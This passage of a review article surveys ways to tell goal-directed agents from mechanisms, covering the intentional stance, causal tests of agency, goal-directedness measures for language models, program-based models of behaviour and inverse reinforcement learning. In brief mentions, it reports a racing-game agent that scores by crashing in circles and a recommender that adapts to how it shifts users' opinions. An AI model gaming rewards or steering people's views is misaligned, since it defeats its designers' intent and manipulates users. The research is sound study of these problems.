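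McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, address a similar question without examining the system's internal workings. They study *as-if agency*, which means treating a system as if it were an agent while leaving open whether it really is one. They assume the observer knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs. The observer then looks for an imagined environment, and an event that counts as success, for which the system's behaviour maximises the chance of succeeding at least once.

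If such an environment exists, the observer can keep updating it as the system acts, and the behaviour will stay optimal. But the updates differ from ordinary Bayesian ones. Suppose a system needs to succeed only once. After its first step it has either succeeded and entered room X, with probability 0.9, or failed and entered room Y, and it can't tell the rooms apart. To succeed on its next step, it would have to press A in X or B in Y. It should press B, because pressing A could only bring a second success. An observer who inferred its beliefs from this choice might conclude that it thinks it is in Y, although it is nine times as likely to be in X. To make sense of such choices, the observer has to update the imagined beliefs as if the system hadn't succeeded yet. McGregor and colleagues call this *value-laden filtering*.

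They also proved that, for any system that responds in a fixed way to its inputs, one can imagine an environment and a goal for which its behaviour is the only optimal one. The proof uses a goal that the system can reach only by doing exactly what it does, much like the utility function that Shah wrote for a twitching robot. Passing this kind of test is therefore no evidence that a system is special. McGregor and colleagues noted that this is a challenge for methods like that of Orseau and colleagues. If the observer allows every goal and every belief, some agent fits any behaviour perfectly, and the answer depends entirely on how probable the observer considered that agent beforehand.

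McGregor and colleagues acknowledged that they could not say which interpretations are better than others, but suspected that limits on a system's memory or reasoning might help. Those limits also complicate their theory. For example, a driver who cannot remember which exits he has passed may do best by choosing at random, and McGregor and colleagues showed that no interpretation of his behaviour updates in the way their theory describes.

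### Changing what actions do

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues criticised the method of Orseau and colleagues for considering only what a system actually does. They gave the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, and so does everything that something trying to block the pipe would do. They added that the method has little to work with when a system makes a single choice between two options, because assuming a goal cannot make so short a record of behaviour much shorter.

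"Discovering Agents" defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The rock won't adapt if somebody widens the pipe. A company that sets prices to maximise its profit will usually change them when it learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price. Dennett's mouse passes an informal version of this test when it takes a fifth step after the bar has moved.

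Kenton and colleagues set out the procedure with a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it slips in the opposite direction a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets it the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. The experimenter can then make three kinds of change, each time letting the mouse learn about it through repeated trials:

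- Move the cheese so that it is usually on the left. A mouse that wants cheese will start going left.
- Make the ice so slippery that the mouse slips three times out of four. It will again start going left, because that now takes it to the right 75% of the time.
- Make the cheese equally likely to appear wherever the mouse ends up, then change the ice. If the mouse no longer adjusts, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

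In this way, the experimenter can discover whether a system has goals and what they are. Kenton and colleagues proved that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals, assuming, among other things, that every agent responds optimally to every change, and that the experimenter can make any relevant change and the agents can find out about it. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a woman who keeps walking to work by route A out of habit after route B becomes shorter. If she didn't adapt at all, the procedure would classify her as a mechanism with respect to her commute.

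The test can also reveal when a designer has misjudged a system. Kenton and colleagues considered a recommendation system that chooses content to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of its users. An earlier analysis had concluded that such a system has no incentive to change people's opinions, because it is rewarded for predicted clicks, not real ones. But the developers might have built the prediction model from data on past users. In that case, if people's opinions had responded differently to the content, the data would have been different, and so would the predictions and recommendations. The system would then be adapting to how it influences people, which Kenton and colleagues count as a sign of goal-directed influence.

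### Measuring how much a goal helps to predict

Kenton and colleagues' test gives only a yes or no answer. The answer also depends on which parts of a situation the modeller labels as changeable mechanisms, and it can change if the modeller labels none, even when the causal facts are the same. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) raises both objections and proposes a measure that comes in degrees, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). MEG measures how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it has a certain goal than by guessing at random.

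The predictions come from the Boltzmann formula. For a utility function U and n available actions, the score for each decision is

MEG = max over β of the average of [ln P(action | U, β) − ln(1/n)]

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes toward it 80% of the time. If cheese is worth 1 and no cheese is worth −1, the best value of β is ln 2, about 0.69, because the formula then gives a move toward the cheese a probability of 80%. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

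Choosing the best β lets imperfect agents count as goal-directed to some extent and makes the units of utility irrelevant. The score is zero for any goal that the system can't affect. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues wanted to measure how unlikely a system's effect on the goal is to be an accident, and always avoiding the cheese is as unlikely to be an accident as always finding it. They noted that anyone who dislikes this result can give such systems a negative score instead.

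When nobody knows the goal, a program can search for the utility function that gives the highest score. To avoid goals like the one Shah invented for the twitching robot, MacDermott and colleagues consider only utility functions that depend on outcomes, such as where the system ends up, and not on its actions.

One experiment tested this in a small grid where a player walks to a goal past a cliff while the wind blows it off course. Scores fell toward zero as the player's moves became more random. A second experiment used players that made no mistakes and enlarged the goal from one square to four. The score for the true goal fell from 37.8 nats to 18.9, because more ways of behaving now reached it, so reaching it was weaker evidence of trying. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed between 32 and 36. The player always headed for the nearest goal squares, so the search could find a narrower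 goal that also fitted its behaviour. A high score therefore shows that some goal predicts the behaviour well, but that goal may not be the player's true one.

### One thermostat, four tests

Suppose a thermostat reads either "cold" or "warm" once a minute. It turns the heater on after "cold" and off after "warm", without fail.

Ten cold readings and ten warm ones barely distinguish an agent from a device. A device model that learns each response by counting gives this record a probability of 1/11 × 1/11 = 1/121. Suppose the observer considers three possible goals for an agent: keeping the room near its setting, making it as hot as possible and making it as cold as possible. Only the first fits, so the agent model gives the record a probability of about 1/3 × 1/21 = 1/63, and the odds are 1.9 to 1 for an agent. With six goals, only one of which fits, the probability falls to 1/126, which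 slightly favours a device. This agrees with Orseau and colleagues, who placed thermostats "on the knife edge" between the two. With three goals and 200 readings, the odds for an agent rise to about 17 to 1, but only because this device model has two error rates to learn and the agent model has one.

The thermostat also has a consistent interpretation. We can match its two internal states to certainty that the room is cold and certainty that it is warm, in an imagined world where readings are always right and heating is worthwhile only in a cold room. Biehl and Virgo's conditions rule out some other interpretations, such as one in which the thermostat believes that its readings are right 85% of the time and that the room never changes. Under that interpretation, it should be 85% sure that the room is cold after one cold reading and 97% sure after two, but its internal state is the same in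 both cases. The conditions still allow an interpretation in which the thermostat has beliefs about the water level in a tank, which is the problem Dennett noticed when he imagined connecting the same device to something else.

Suppose somebody replaces the heater with a cooler. The thermostat still turns it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so the thermostat isn't an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have made the thermostat turn it on when the room is hot. Kenton and colleagues therefore concluded that the thermostat and the process that created it are together an agent. They treated most AI systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) in the same way. Once training has ended and the policy is frozen, such a system won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects,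 although it would have learned a different policy if it had been trained under the new conditions. A system that kept learning while in use could be an agent on its own by this definition.

MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives the original thermostat the maximum score of 0.69 nats per decision for the goal of keeping the room near its setting. Disconnecting the heater reduces the score to zero, because the thermostat no longer affects the temperature. Installing the cooler returns the score to 0.69, because the thermostat now moves the temperature away from the setting every time.

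The cooler makes the thermostat fail Kenton and colleagues' test but doesn't lower its MEG score. The failure is the more useful warning for someone who has to predict the thermostat. Before the change, the goal and the switching rule led to the same predictions. Afterwards, the rule still leads to correct ones, but anyone who expects the thermostat to keep the room comfortable will keep making wrong predictions until they revise their model.

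### Do language models pursue the goals they are given?

MacDermott and colleagues warned that measuring a language model's goal-directedness by the text it produces wouldn't be very informative, since almost any text fits the goal of writing that text. Researchers have instead given models tasks with a definite outcome, such as building a tower or crossing a maze. They have mostly measured how well a given goal predicts what a model does, without testing whether a mechanism predicts it better.

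A model may fail at a task because it isn't able to do it or because it doesn't make full use of its abilities. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated the two with the formula

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give an average height of 15 cm, and the model's abilities would allow 18 cm. If its towers average 17 cm, it scores 2/3. A model that measures blocks badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its poor measurements allow.

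Everitt and colleagues tested the parts of the task separately to estimate what each model could achieve. They asked each model to find the height of a single block with an unreliable measuring tool that it could use any number of times. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured just as carefully during the full task. In other tasks, models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or build those towers despite random disruptions.

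The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models that have since fallen well behind the best. Most didn't make full use of their abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but it still didn't make full use of its abilities. An observer who assumed that these models would do everything they could to reach the goal would have predicted too many measurements.

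Everitt and colleagues scored models only on the goal in the prompt, so a low score could mean that a model was pursuing another goal. They pointed out that developers sometimes train models to keep their answers short and finish quickly, which conflicts with careful measuring.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined tests of behaviour with an attempt to read a model's beliefs. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small model from OpenAI, find its way across grids with walls. The model chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than incidental features of the layout.

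The model's behaviour with keys fitted the goal less well. When it needed a key to open a door, it always succeeded. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistakes took it toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suspected that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A predictor could predict its behaviour better by considering this habit as well as its goal, just as Jacob and colleagues combined imitation and search to predict chess moves.

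To find out what the model believed about the grid, Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to reconstruct a map from the model's internal activity. The maps were blurred but usually placed the model and its goal within about two squares of their true positions. The researchers then worked out the best moves on each map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were best moves on the reconstructed map. These mistakes could therefore have been sensible choices based on false beliefs.

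This is weaker evidence than it may seem. Some mistaken moves will look right on an inaccurate map by chance, and on average the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues also tried to change the model's moves by altering its internal activity. Altering a single layer had no effect, but altering all layers at once did. They have shown that the model contains information about the grid, but not that it uses the reconstructed map to choose its moves.

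In both studies, the researchers chose the goal and told the model what it was. Discovering an unknown goal is harder. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) criticises attempts to measure goal-directedness from behaviour. According to Arghal and colleagues' summary, it argues that such methods fail when goals are vague, when the agent is uncertain and when several agents interact.

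*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares language models with animals. We can infer from a dog's behaviour what it believes about unattended food because we are fairly sure the dog wants to eat it. We don't know which drives, if any, a language model has, so we can't infer its beliefs from its actions in the same way. In ordinary conversation we also can't check a model's words against its actions, because all it does is produce words. The paper suggests studying models that write software or carry out tasks, since their actions can contradict their words.

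## When does a mechanistic model predict better?

A man has driven to work along Bridge Street on each of the last 100 mornings. We could predict tomorrow's route with a habit model, which counts the routes he has taken, or a goal model, which assumes he wants to arrive quickly. Suppose Bridge Street takes 20 minutes, Mill Lane 25 and the ring road 35. If the habit model starts with an imaginary count of one for each route, it gives Bridge Street a probability of 101/103, or 98%. A Boltzmann goal model with β = 0.8, in which each minute of driving lowers a route's value by one unit, also gives 98%.

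Then the council closes Bridge Street. If we remove it from the habit model, the other two routes have equal counts, so the model gives each a probability of 50%. The goal model gives Mill Lane a probability of more than 99.9%, although he has never driven along it.

This prediction depends on getting his goals and beliefs right. If he has never heard of Mill Lane, he will probably take the ring road, and if he used Bridge Street because of its bakery, journey times may not help much in predicting his route. We could use the habit model without this information while the road was open.

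### When a shortcut opens

A closed road forces a driver to change his route, but a new shortcut doesn't. If the council opens a shortcut that takes 15 minutes, the goal model predicts that he will use it. The habit model predicts that he will stay on Bridge Street, and this time it may be right.

Which model predicts better depends partly on how much practice the agent has had. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which Adams trained rats to press a lever for food, then put them off the food by pairing it with illness while the lever was absent. When the lever came back, rats with moderate training left it alone, but rats with extensive training went on pressing it. The usual explanation is that animals can either plan, using what they know about the consequences, or repeat what has been rewarded before. Repeating takes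 less effort, but it doesn't adjust until the animal has experienced the new result. With practice, control shifts from planning to habit. Both groups pressed the lever before the food was paired with illness, but afterwards a goal model predicts the moderately trained rats better and a mechanistic model predicts the extensively trained ones better.

Gershman and colleagues tested whether people allow for habit when they predict each other. They showed 264 adults a map on which a commuter took the shortest route either two or eight times before a shortcut opened. 94% of the observers expected the commuter to take the shortcut after two repetitions, and 86% did after eight. Yet in an earlier study of virtual mazes, most people who had repeated a route nine times missed half of the shortcuts that later became available. The tasks differed, but the comparison suggests that the observers relied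 too heavily on the goal model.

Observers expected habit more often in a story about a man starting a new job. His office doorknob jams if he turns it counter-clockwise, and he knows this, but his doorknobs at home all turn that way. They rated what he would do from 0 (certainly the wrong way) to 100 (certainly the right way). The average was 41. It fell to 33 when he was late for a meeting and acted at once, and rose to 64 when he hesitated first. These predictions about an imaginary man don't measure how often real people turn the knob the wrong way. But the observers used reasonable cues, because there is evidence that people act more from habit when they respond quickly or have something else on their minds.

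### Learning to predict another driver

A robot car merging into traffic needs to predict how other drivers will react if it moves in front of them, a situation it may never have seen. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) compared the two kinds of model on this problem in a simulation of human–robot interaction (HRI). The robot starts in the middle of three lanes. Two trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes, and a person is driving behind the robot in the middle or left lane. The robot does best if it moves into the left lane in front of the person, who will slow down to make room. If it waits for the person to pass, it loses time.

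The "person" was also a program. It planned five steps ahead, trading off progress against collisions, lane edges, leaving the road and harsh steering or acceleration. Swamy and colleagues tried two ways of predicting it:

- The *theory-of-mind learner* assumed that the person was making a trade-off of this kind and estimated how much weight each consideration had. This is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which means inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. The learner also assumed that the person knew what the robot was about to do.
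- The *black-box learner* was a neural network that predicted the person's movements from the positions and recent movements of both cars and from the robot's plan. It made no assumptions about what the person wanted.

The theory-of-mind learner and the network both learned first from recordings of the person driving alone. With no further data, the robot that used the theory-of-mind learner merged in front of the person. The recordings contained no reactions to another car, but the learner had a built-in term for avoiding collisions, so it predicted that the person would make room. The network had no data connecting the person's movements with the robot's, so it predicted that the person would drive on regardless, and the robot waited.

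More data didn't necessarily help the network. Recordings of the robot driving nearby at a constant speed showed only mild reactions, and the network could not extrapolate from these to the strong reaction a merge would cause. Letting the robot collect its own data didn't work either, because the network predicted no reaction, so the robot never tried to merge and never recorded a reaction. The network did as well as the theory-of-mind learner only when Swamy and colleagues added examples of the best manoeuvre, which they could produce because they had written the person's program. Even then it needed about ten times as much data. A third robot, which learned by trial and error without predicting the person, needed several orders of magnitude more data and still did much worse.

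A network's mistakes can also compound as it predicts further ahead, because each one may lead to a situation it has not learned about. If it makes mistakes at a rate ε in familiar situations, its total error over T steps can grow in proportion to εT², so predicting twice as far ahead could produce four times the error.

The theory-of-mind learner had a large advantage in this comparison because the simulated person behaved exactly as the learner assumed. Swamy and colleagues also pointed out that the learner would have got stuck, as the network did, if it had started with no weight on avoiding collisions and the data had shown no reactions.

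### When the assumptions are wrong

Real drivers would not match the assumptions so well, so Swamy and colleagues rewrote the person's program in eight ways. One version could not see cars in its blind spots, and another planned only one step ahead. A nervous version stopped whenever a car came close behind, and an aggressive version tried to stay in front of the robot. With these changes, the theory-of-mind learner was wrong about how the person planned or what they cared about.

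The robot still did better with it when data was scarce. With enough data, the robot did equally well with the network in most versions, but never better.

Swamy and colleagues measured how well the robot drove, not how accurate its predictions were, so their result doesn't show that the theory-of-mind learner predicted people better. With the aggressive driver, the learner wrongly predicted that the person would slow down a lot. The robot could plan only a few steps ahead, and an accurate prediction would have made merging look like a bad idea over that period. Merging was better in the longer run, so the wrong prediction made up for the robot's short planning horizon. In another task the two errors could make each other worse. Swamy and colleagues expected that a black-box learner would usually do better once it had enough of the right data.

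The task can also hide the difference between a good model and a poor one. In an earlier version of the task, the robot came up behind the person and tried to make them move aside. Almost any prediction had the person leaving the lane, so even a poor model led to the right plan.

Finally, Swamy and colleagues trained both learners on the original person and tested them, without retraining, on the rewritten ones. The theory-of-mind learner generally transferred better, partly because several of the rewritten drivers were slower. This made merging easier, while the network's predictions got worse because it had not been trained on such slow driving.

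A mechanistic model can predict real people better than a planning model when the task is familiar. On Kim and colleagues' simulated highway, a network that imitated drivers predicted their actions better than any of the planning models did. That network had learned from people doing what it was predicting, whereas Swamy and colleagues' network had to predict a reaction missing from its recordings.

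### Writing habits as programs

A mechanistic model doesn't have to start from nothing, as a neural network more or less does. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* begins with the idea that much everyday behaviour follows short scripts, such as waiting for the green light and then crossing. Its method, called ROTE, looks for such scripts after watching an agent for only a few moves:

1. A language model writes many short Python programs that could explain what the agent has done so far. Its instructions tell it to assume that the agent follows fixed rules.
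2. At each step, the action that a program predicts gets a probability of 1 − ε, and the other actions share the remaining ε.
3. Bayes' rule weights the programs: P(program | record) ∝ P(program) × the product of the probabilities it gave to the agent's actions.
4. The most probable programs run from the current situation, and their predictions count in proportion to their weights.

Suppose there are six possible actions and ε is 0.1. The action a program predicts has a probability of 0.9, and each of the other five has a probability of 0.02. If one program predicts that the agent will patrol from wall to wall and another that it will fetch a blue block, they may agree for several moves. When the agent walks past the block, the odds shift by a factor of 0.9/0.02, or 45, in favour of the patrol program. As with Orseau and colleagues' agents, a mistake makes a program less likely but doesn't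 rule it out.

The first tests of ROTE used a small grid with walls and coloured blocks, where each agent followed one of ten hand-written scripts. Most scripts were patrols, such as going left until reaching a wall and then going right, but three searched for the best path to a block or corner. A program that reproduces one of these three has to contain something like a goal, so ROTE's programs are not always as mechanistic as the finite-state controllers used as sub-intentional models in interactive POMDPs.

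Ten people then acted out the same ten scripts without seeing the code. The researchers also tested ROTE in a household simulator, where it predicted which tool an AI agent doing chores would use next. They compared it with a neural network trained to imitate, a language model that predicted the next action directly, and an automated inverse planner. The planner used a language model to propose goals and beliefs, then calculated which best explained the behaviour. The researchers reported gains of up to 50% over these methods. For three of the methods, the table shows the best accuracy achieved with any of three small language models, alongside the accuracy of random guessing.

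| What the method had to predict | ROTE | Language model alone | Inverse planner | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents, about ten moves ahead | 52% | 34% | 20% | 17% |
| People, about ten moves ahead | 33% | 18% | 16% | 17% |
| Household agents, next tool | 54% | 33% | 5% | 5% |

The inverse planner did no better than random guessing in two of the three tests, and with two of the three language models it got nothing right. This suggests that the planner wasn't working properly, since even a crude guess about an agent's goal should help to predict what a robot tidying up toys will do. The comparison shows that ROTE works better than this automated way of inferring goals, but not how it would compare with a planner given the possible goals in advance, like the one Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built.

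The test with people also favoured scripts, because the researchers had told participants to follow scripts. Participants who chose for themselves what to do with the blocks might have been harder to describe in a few lines of code.

### Where ROTE did well and badly

The researchers asked another 25 people to predict what the ten players would do next. ROTE's accuracy on the next move was not significantly different from theirs, although they had seen three earlier examples of each player's behaviour and ROTE had seen none. ROTE did better than people on some repetitive behaviour, such as moving in an L-shape, but worse on the clockwise patrol and on tasks with a clear purpose, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

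ROTE's programs transferred to new settings better than the other methods did. The researchers gave ROTE 20 steps of an agent's behaviour in one grid, moved the agent to a different grid and used the same programs, unrevised, to predict its next ten moves. ROTE's accuracy fell but remained higher than that of the other methods. A rule such as "follow the wall clockwise" applies wherever there are walls, so a model can work in new circumstances without attributing goals to the agent, although Swamy and colleagues' results might suggest otherwise. A rule transfers when it refers to features that the old and new situations share. The habit model of the commuter failed because it recorded only the names of roads.

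Training on a wide range of behaviour may also help a mechanistic model predict behaviour in new settings. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) found that a model trained on 160 psychology experiments could apply what it had learned to studies of how programmers understand code.

ROTE does most of its computation at the start. For a single prediction, it was slower than the imitating network or the language model alone because it first had to write and compare programs. It could then run those programs many steps ahead with almost no further computation, while the methods that queried a language model at every step had to start again each time. An inverse planner has to compute what the agent would do under each possible goal, so it needs more computation as the number of goals grows.

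The researchers also tried forcing the programs into the strict form of a finite-state controller. This did little harm on the grid, where the scripts had that form. In the household simulator, it reduced accuracy from 54% to 44% with ROTE's usual language model. They took this as a sign that inverse planning may work better for goal-directed agents that can't see everything around them. But with a different language model, the strict form did better than the looser one, at 51% to 44%, though that difference is within the uncertainty of the figures. The drop in accuracy may therefore be due to the language model rather than the task.

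### Rebuilding players from their games

Code also has the advantage that an observer can test and correct it. In *RevengeBench*, Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models watch hidden programs play five games, including poker and a robot battle, and try to write programs that would act the same way. The models could revise their programs over five rounds. They could also design opponents to see how the hidden program would react, much as Kenton and colleagues changed the ice under the mouse.

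Rahmani and colleagues measured how far each reconstruction's actions were from the hidden player's, on a scale from 0 for identical actions to 1. If a simple starting program had a distance of 0.5 and the final reconstruction 0.15, the model would have closed 70% of the gap. The twelve models' averages ranged from 34% to 72%. In one game, GPT-5 worked out that the hidden player avoided unsafe moves, headed for the nearest food and preferred moving vertically when two moves were equally good. Heading for food looks like a goal, but the preference for vertical moves would be hard to explain by the player's goals.

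They also tried a small version of ROTE's approach, in which a model wrote five programs after one round of observation, then selected among them with a Bayesian method. For GPT-5, the average distance was 0.23 with this method, 0.16 when it revised a single program, and 0.15 when it also designed opponents. Most of the improvement therefore came from revising. This isn't a full test of ROTE, which normally considers more programs and replaces unlikely ones as it goes.

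The hidden players in *RevengeBench* were all programs, so it doesn't show whether code describes people well. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) applies a similar method to human mistakes. In its puzzles, people try to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. When someone gives a wrong answer, a language model edits a program to find a faulty rule that would produce it. This yielded 8,246 different programs that explain people's errors, much as the rule about subtracting the smaller digit explained the boy's wrong change. Explaining one wrong answer is easier than predicting the next, though, and a faulty rule helps with prediction only if the person applies it again.

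### What goals can predict from a few examples

Someone's habits are little help in predicting a choice they have never faced. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* describes a psychology experiment that illustrates this. An agent jumps over a low wall to reach one target but refuses to jump over a medium wall for it. For another target, it jumps over the medium wall but refuses a high one. When both targets are then available at once, observers expect the agent to choose the second, because the agent was willing to make more effort to reach that one.

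Counting past choices would not help, since the agent reached each target once, refused each once, and never had to choose between them. A goal model needs only these four examples, because if the agent will make a medium jump for the second target but not for the first, it must value the second more.

Such models have usually been laborious to build. According to the paper, programs that combine physics with goal inference typically run to thousands of lines. With specialised languages, a programmer can describe the agent's body and its mind in two short, separate programs. The combined model makes the same prediction as the observers. This approach reduces the programmer's work but does not necessarily reduce the amount of computation.

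### Seeing other people as following a script

People also switch between explaining each other's behaviour by goals and by scripts. A customer ordering coffee doesn't usually wonder why the barista asks about milk. Ullman and Bass (2024) argue in *The Detection of Automatic Behavior in Other People* that in such cases we see the other person as following a script and don't look for beliefs or desires.

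In one survey, 2,962 American adults estimated what share of their interactions over the past week had involved somebody acting automatically. The average answer was about 45%, but answers clustered around 30% and 70%. Many people described shop assistants and telemarketers, and some described a spouse murmuring agreement while looking at a phone. People probably forget many routine encounters, so the true figure could be quite different.

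In a second study, people watched 90 short videos, including advertisements, news clips and cooking lessons, and rated how automatic the speakers seemed. When Ullman and Bass repeatedly split the raters into two random groups, the groups' average ratings correlated at about 0.94. People made these judgements in under six seconds, and their ratings were mostly unrelated to how likeable, engaging or convincing they found the speakers. In *Teaching Without Thinking*, Bass, Espinoza and colleagues (2024) identified some possible cues for such judgements in the classroom, including repetition and a lack of "ums" and "uhs".

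Observers can agree and still be wrong, since an actor can rehearse hesitations and a nervous speaker can sound robotic while thinking hard. Neither study checked whether the speakers were acting automatically, or whether people predicted them better after deciding that they were. Ullman and Bass suspect that people have a separate mental system for understanding scripts, but acknowledge that their data don't settle this. The barista may also want to do the job well, but Ullman and Bass think that anyone who adds this desire to the explanation should show that it explains something the script doesn't.

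People also care about how a mechanism works when they can see it. Bigelow and Ullman (2025), in *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior*, showed people pairs of programs that each steered a robot through the same maze. In their larger experiment, 66% preferred the shorter of two programs that performed equally well, and 62% preferred the one that could solve more mazes, although both robots had behaved alike in the maze they saw. When asked directly which program would solve more mazes, only 63% chose correctly. A person who chooses a mechanistic model by reading its code may therefore misjudge how well it will work in new settings.

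### Predicting people from their roles

A passenger can predict that a ticket inspector she has never met will ask to see her ticket, without knowing his habits or what he wants. In *The Institutional Stance*, Jara-Ettinger and Dunham (2025) propose that people have a way of understanding such situations that is as powerful as their understanding of minds. In their account, people represent a group as a set of connected roles, each with rules about what its holder should do. They think people use these roles to understand behaviour that the rules constrain, and use beliefs and desires to understand behaviour that the rules leave open.

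The institutional stance predicts what somebody will do from the part they play in a larger system. It therefore has something in common with Dennett's design stance, though it is not one of his three. It also reduces the need for data, since the passenger can apply what they learned from other inspectors to this one. Ullman and Bass distinguish it from seeing people as automatic. A bank, for example, may expect its staff to hold certain beliefs and pursue certain aims, whereas a script can run without either.

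Jara-Ettinger and Dunham argue that people understand social life by reasoning about both minds and institutions. A train passenger normally expects the inspector to ask for her ticket. If the train fills with smoke, she will instead expect him to look for a way out, or perhaps to follow the emergency procedure and help everyone else leave first.

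## What happens when a person's values are inferred as if the person were rational?

A man who wishes he could quit smoking lights a cigarette after lunch every day. We can predict the next one from habit alone. But if we infer his values by assuming that he acts rationally, we will take every cigarette as further evidence that he wants to smoke. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses a case like this to show that a model can predict someone well and still be wrong about what he values, which is a problem if a machine relies on the model to choose things on his behalf.

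### Working backwards from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function and a machine learns to earn as much reward as it can. It is hard to write one that captures what the programmer intended. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention a program for the racing game *CoastRunners* that never finished the course, because it had found that it could score more by crashing round in circles. Inverse reinforcement learning avoids writing the reward function by hand. The machine watches someone behave and works out what reward function would explain it:

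P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

Here R is a possible reward function. To calculate P(behaviour | R), the observer needs a *behavioural model*, a rule for how a person with reward function R would act.

Suppose a man takes an apple instead of a pear on nine mornings out of ten. If he always picks what he values most, he must value the two equally, since otherwise he would always take the same one. If he is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, he values the apple more by ln 9, or about 2.2. If he grabs whichever fruit is at the front of the bowl, his choices are no evidence of his tastes. An observer has to choose between these models before inferring anything about his values from what he picks.

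Skalse and Abate (2023) write in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume perfect choice, Boltzmann rationality or *maximal causal entropy*, in which a person maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping her actions random. All three treat people as rational apart from some noise. This matters less if the aim is only to imitate a skilled driver or pilot, because the inferred reward function can be wrong as long as it produces good driving or flying. Skalse and Abate were mainly concerned with using these methods to find out what someone really wants.

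### The doughnut shop

Evans and colleagues imagined a woman called Alice walking through a small town to get something to eat. She sets off on the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but on the way she passes a doughnut shop and eats there instead. Another branch of the shop is slightly closer to where she started.

A rational agent who knows the town would not take her route. If she wanted the café, she should have kept walking, and if she wanted a doughnut, she should have gone to the nearer branch. An observer who assumes she is rational apart from random mistakes has to attribute part of the walk to chance.

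Hyperbolic discounting can explain all of it. Suppose Alice divides each pleasure or regret by one plus the number of steps until she feels it. A doughnut gives her 10 units of pleasure when she eats it and 8 units of regret one step later, for an undiscounted total of 2. The café, which is three steps beyond the shop, gives her 4 units of pleasure at once and 6 a step later, for an undiscounted total of 10.

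| Steps to the doughnut shop | Value of the doughnut | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| 1 | 2.33 | 1.80 |
| 0 | 6.00 | 2.20 |

She prefers the café until she is one step from the shop, and then changes her mind. The nearer branch, five steps from her starting point, was worth only 0.52 to her when she set off, so she had no reason to go there. An observer who knows that she discounts this way can conclude that she values the café more than the doughnut, because she set out for it. He can also conclude that she doesn't value it far more, because if the café were worth three times as much to her, she would have walked past the shop.

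This explanation also assumes that Alice didn't see the temptation coming. Evans and colleagues call such a planner *naive*. Beth, a *sophisticated* planner, has the same tastes but knows she would give in, so she takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that only exponential discounting rules out such changes of mind. Anyone who models people with another kind of discounting therefore also has to choose how those people plan, for example whether they are naive or sophisticated.

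In another example, the observer sees the same person make three trips, two ending at the doughnut shop and one taking the long way round to the café. A model without time inconsistency infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise. The model that allows for naive and sophisticated planners gives a probability of only 0.59 that she prefers the café. A lunch service using this model would probably bring her a salad, whereas one using the first model would bring her doughnuts.

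To check whether such inferences were sensible, Evans and colleagues showed the three trips to 50 people, and 54% thought Alice preferred the café. The margin of error was about seven points, so this is compatible with an even split. When 31 people explained a single trip without any background, they suggested more often that she didn't know the nearer branch was open, or liked the second branch better, than that she had given in to temptation. Another group, who had already seen her choose the café twice, rated temptation as the most plausible explanation. The experiments show that people consider things like temptation and ignorance when judging what others want, but not that their judgements are correct.

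### A maximiser, a minimiser or a reflex

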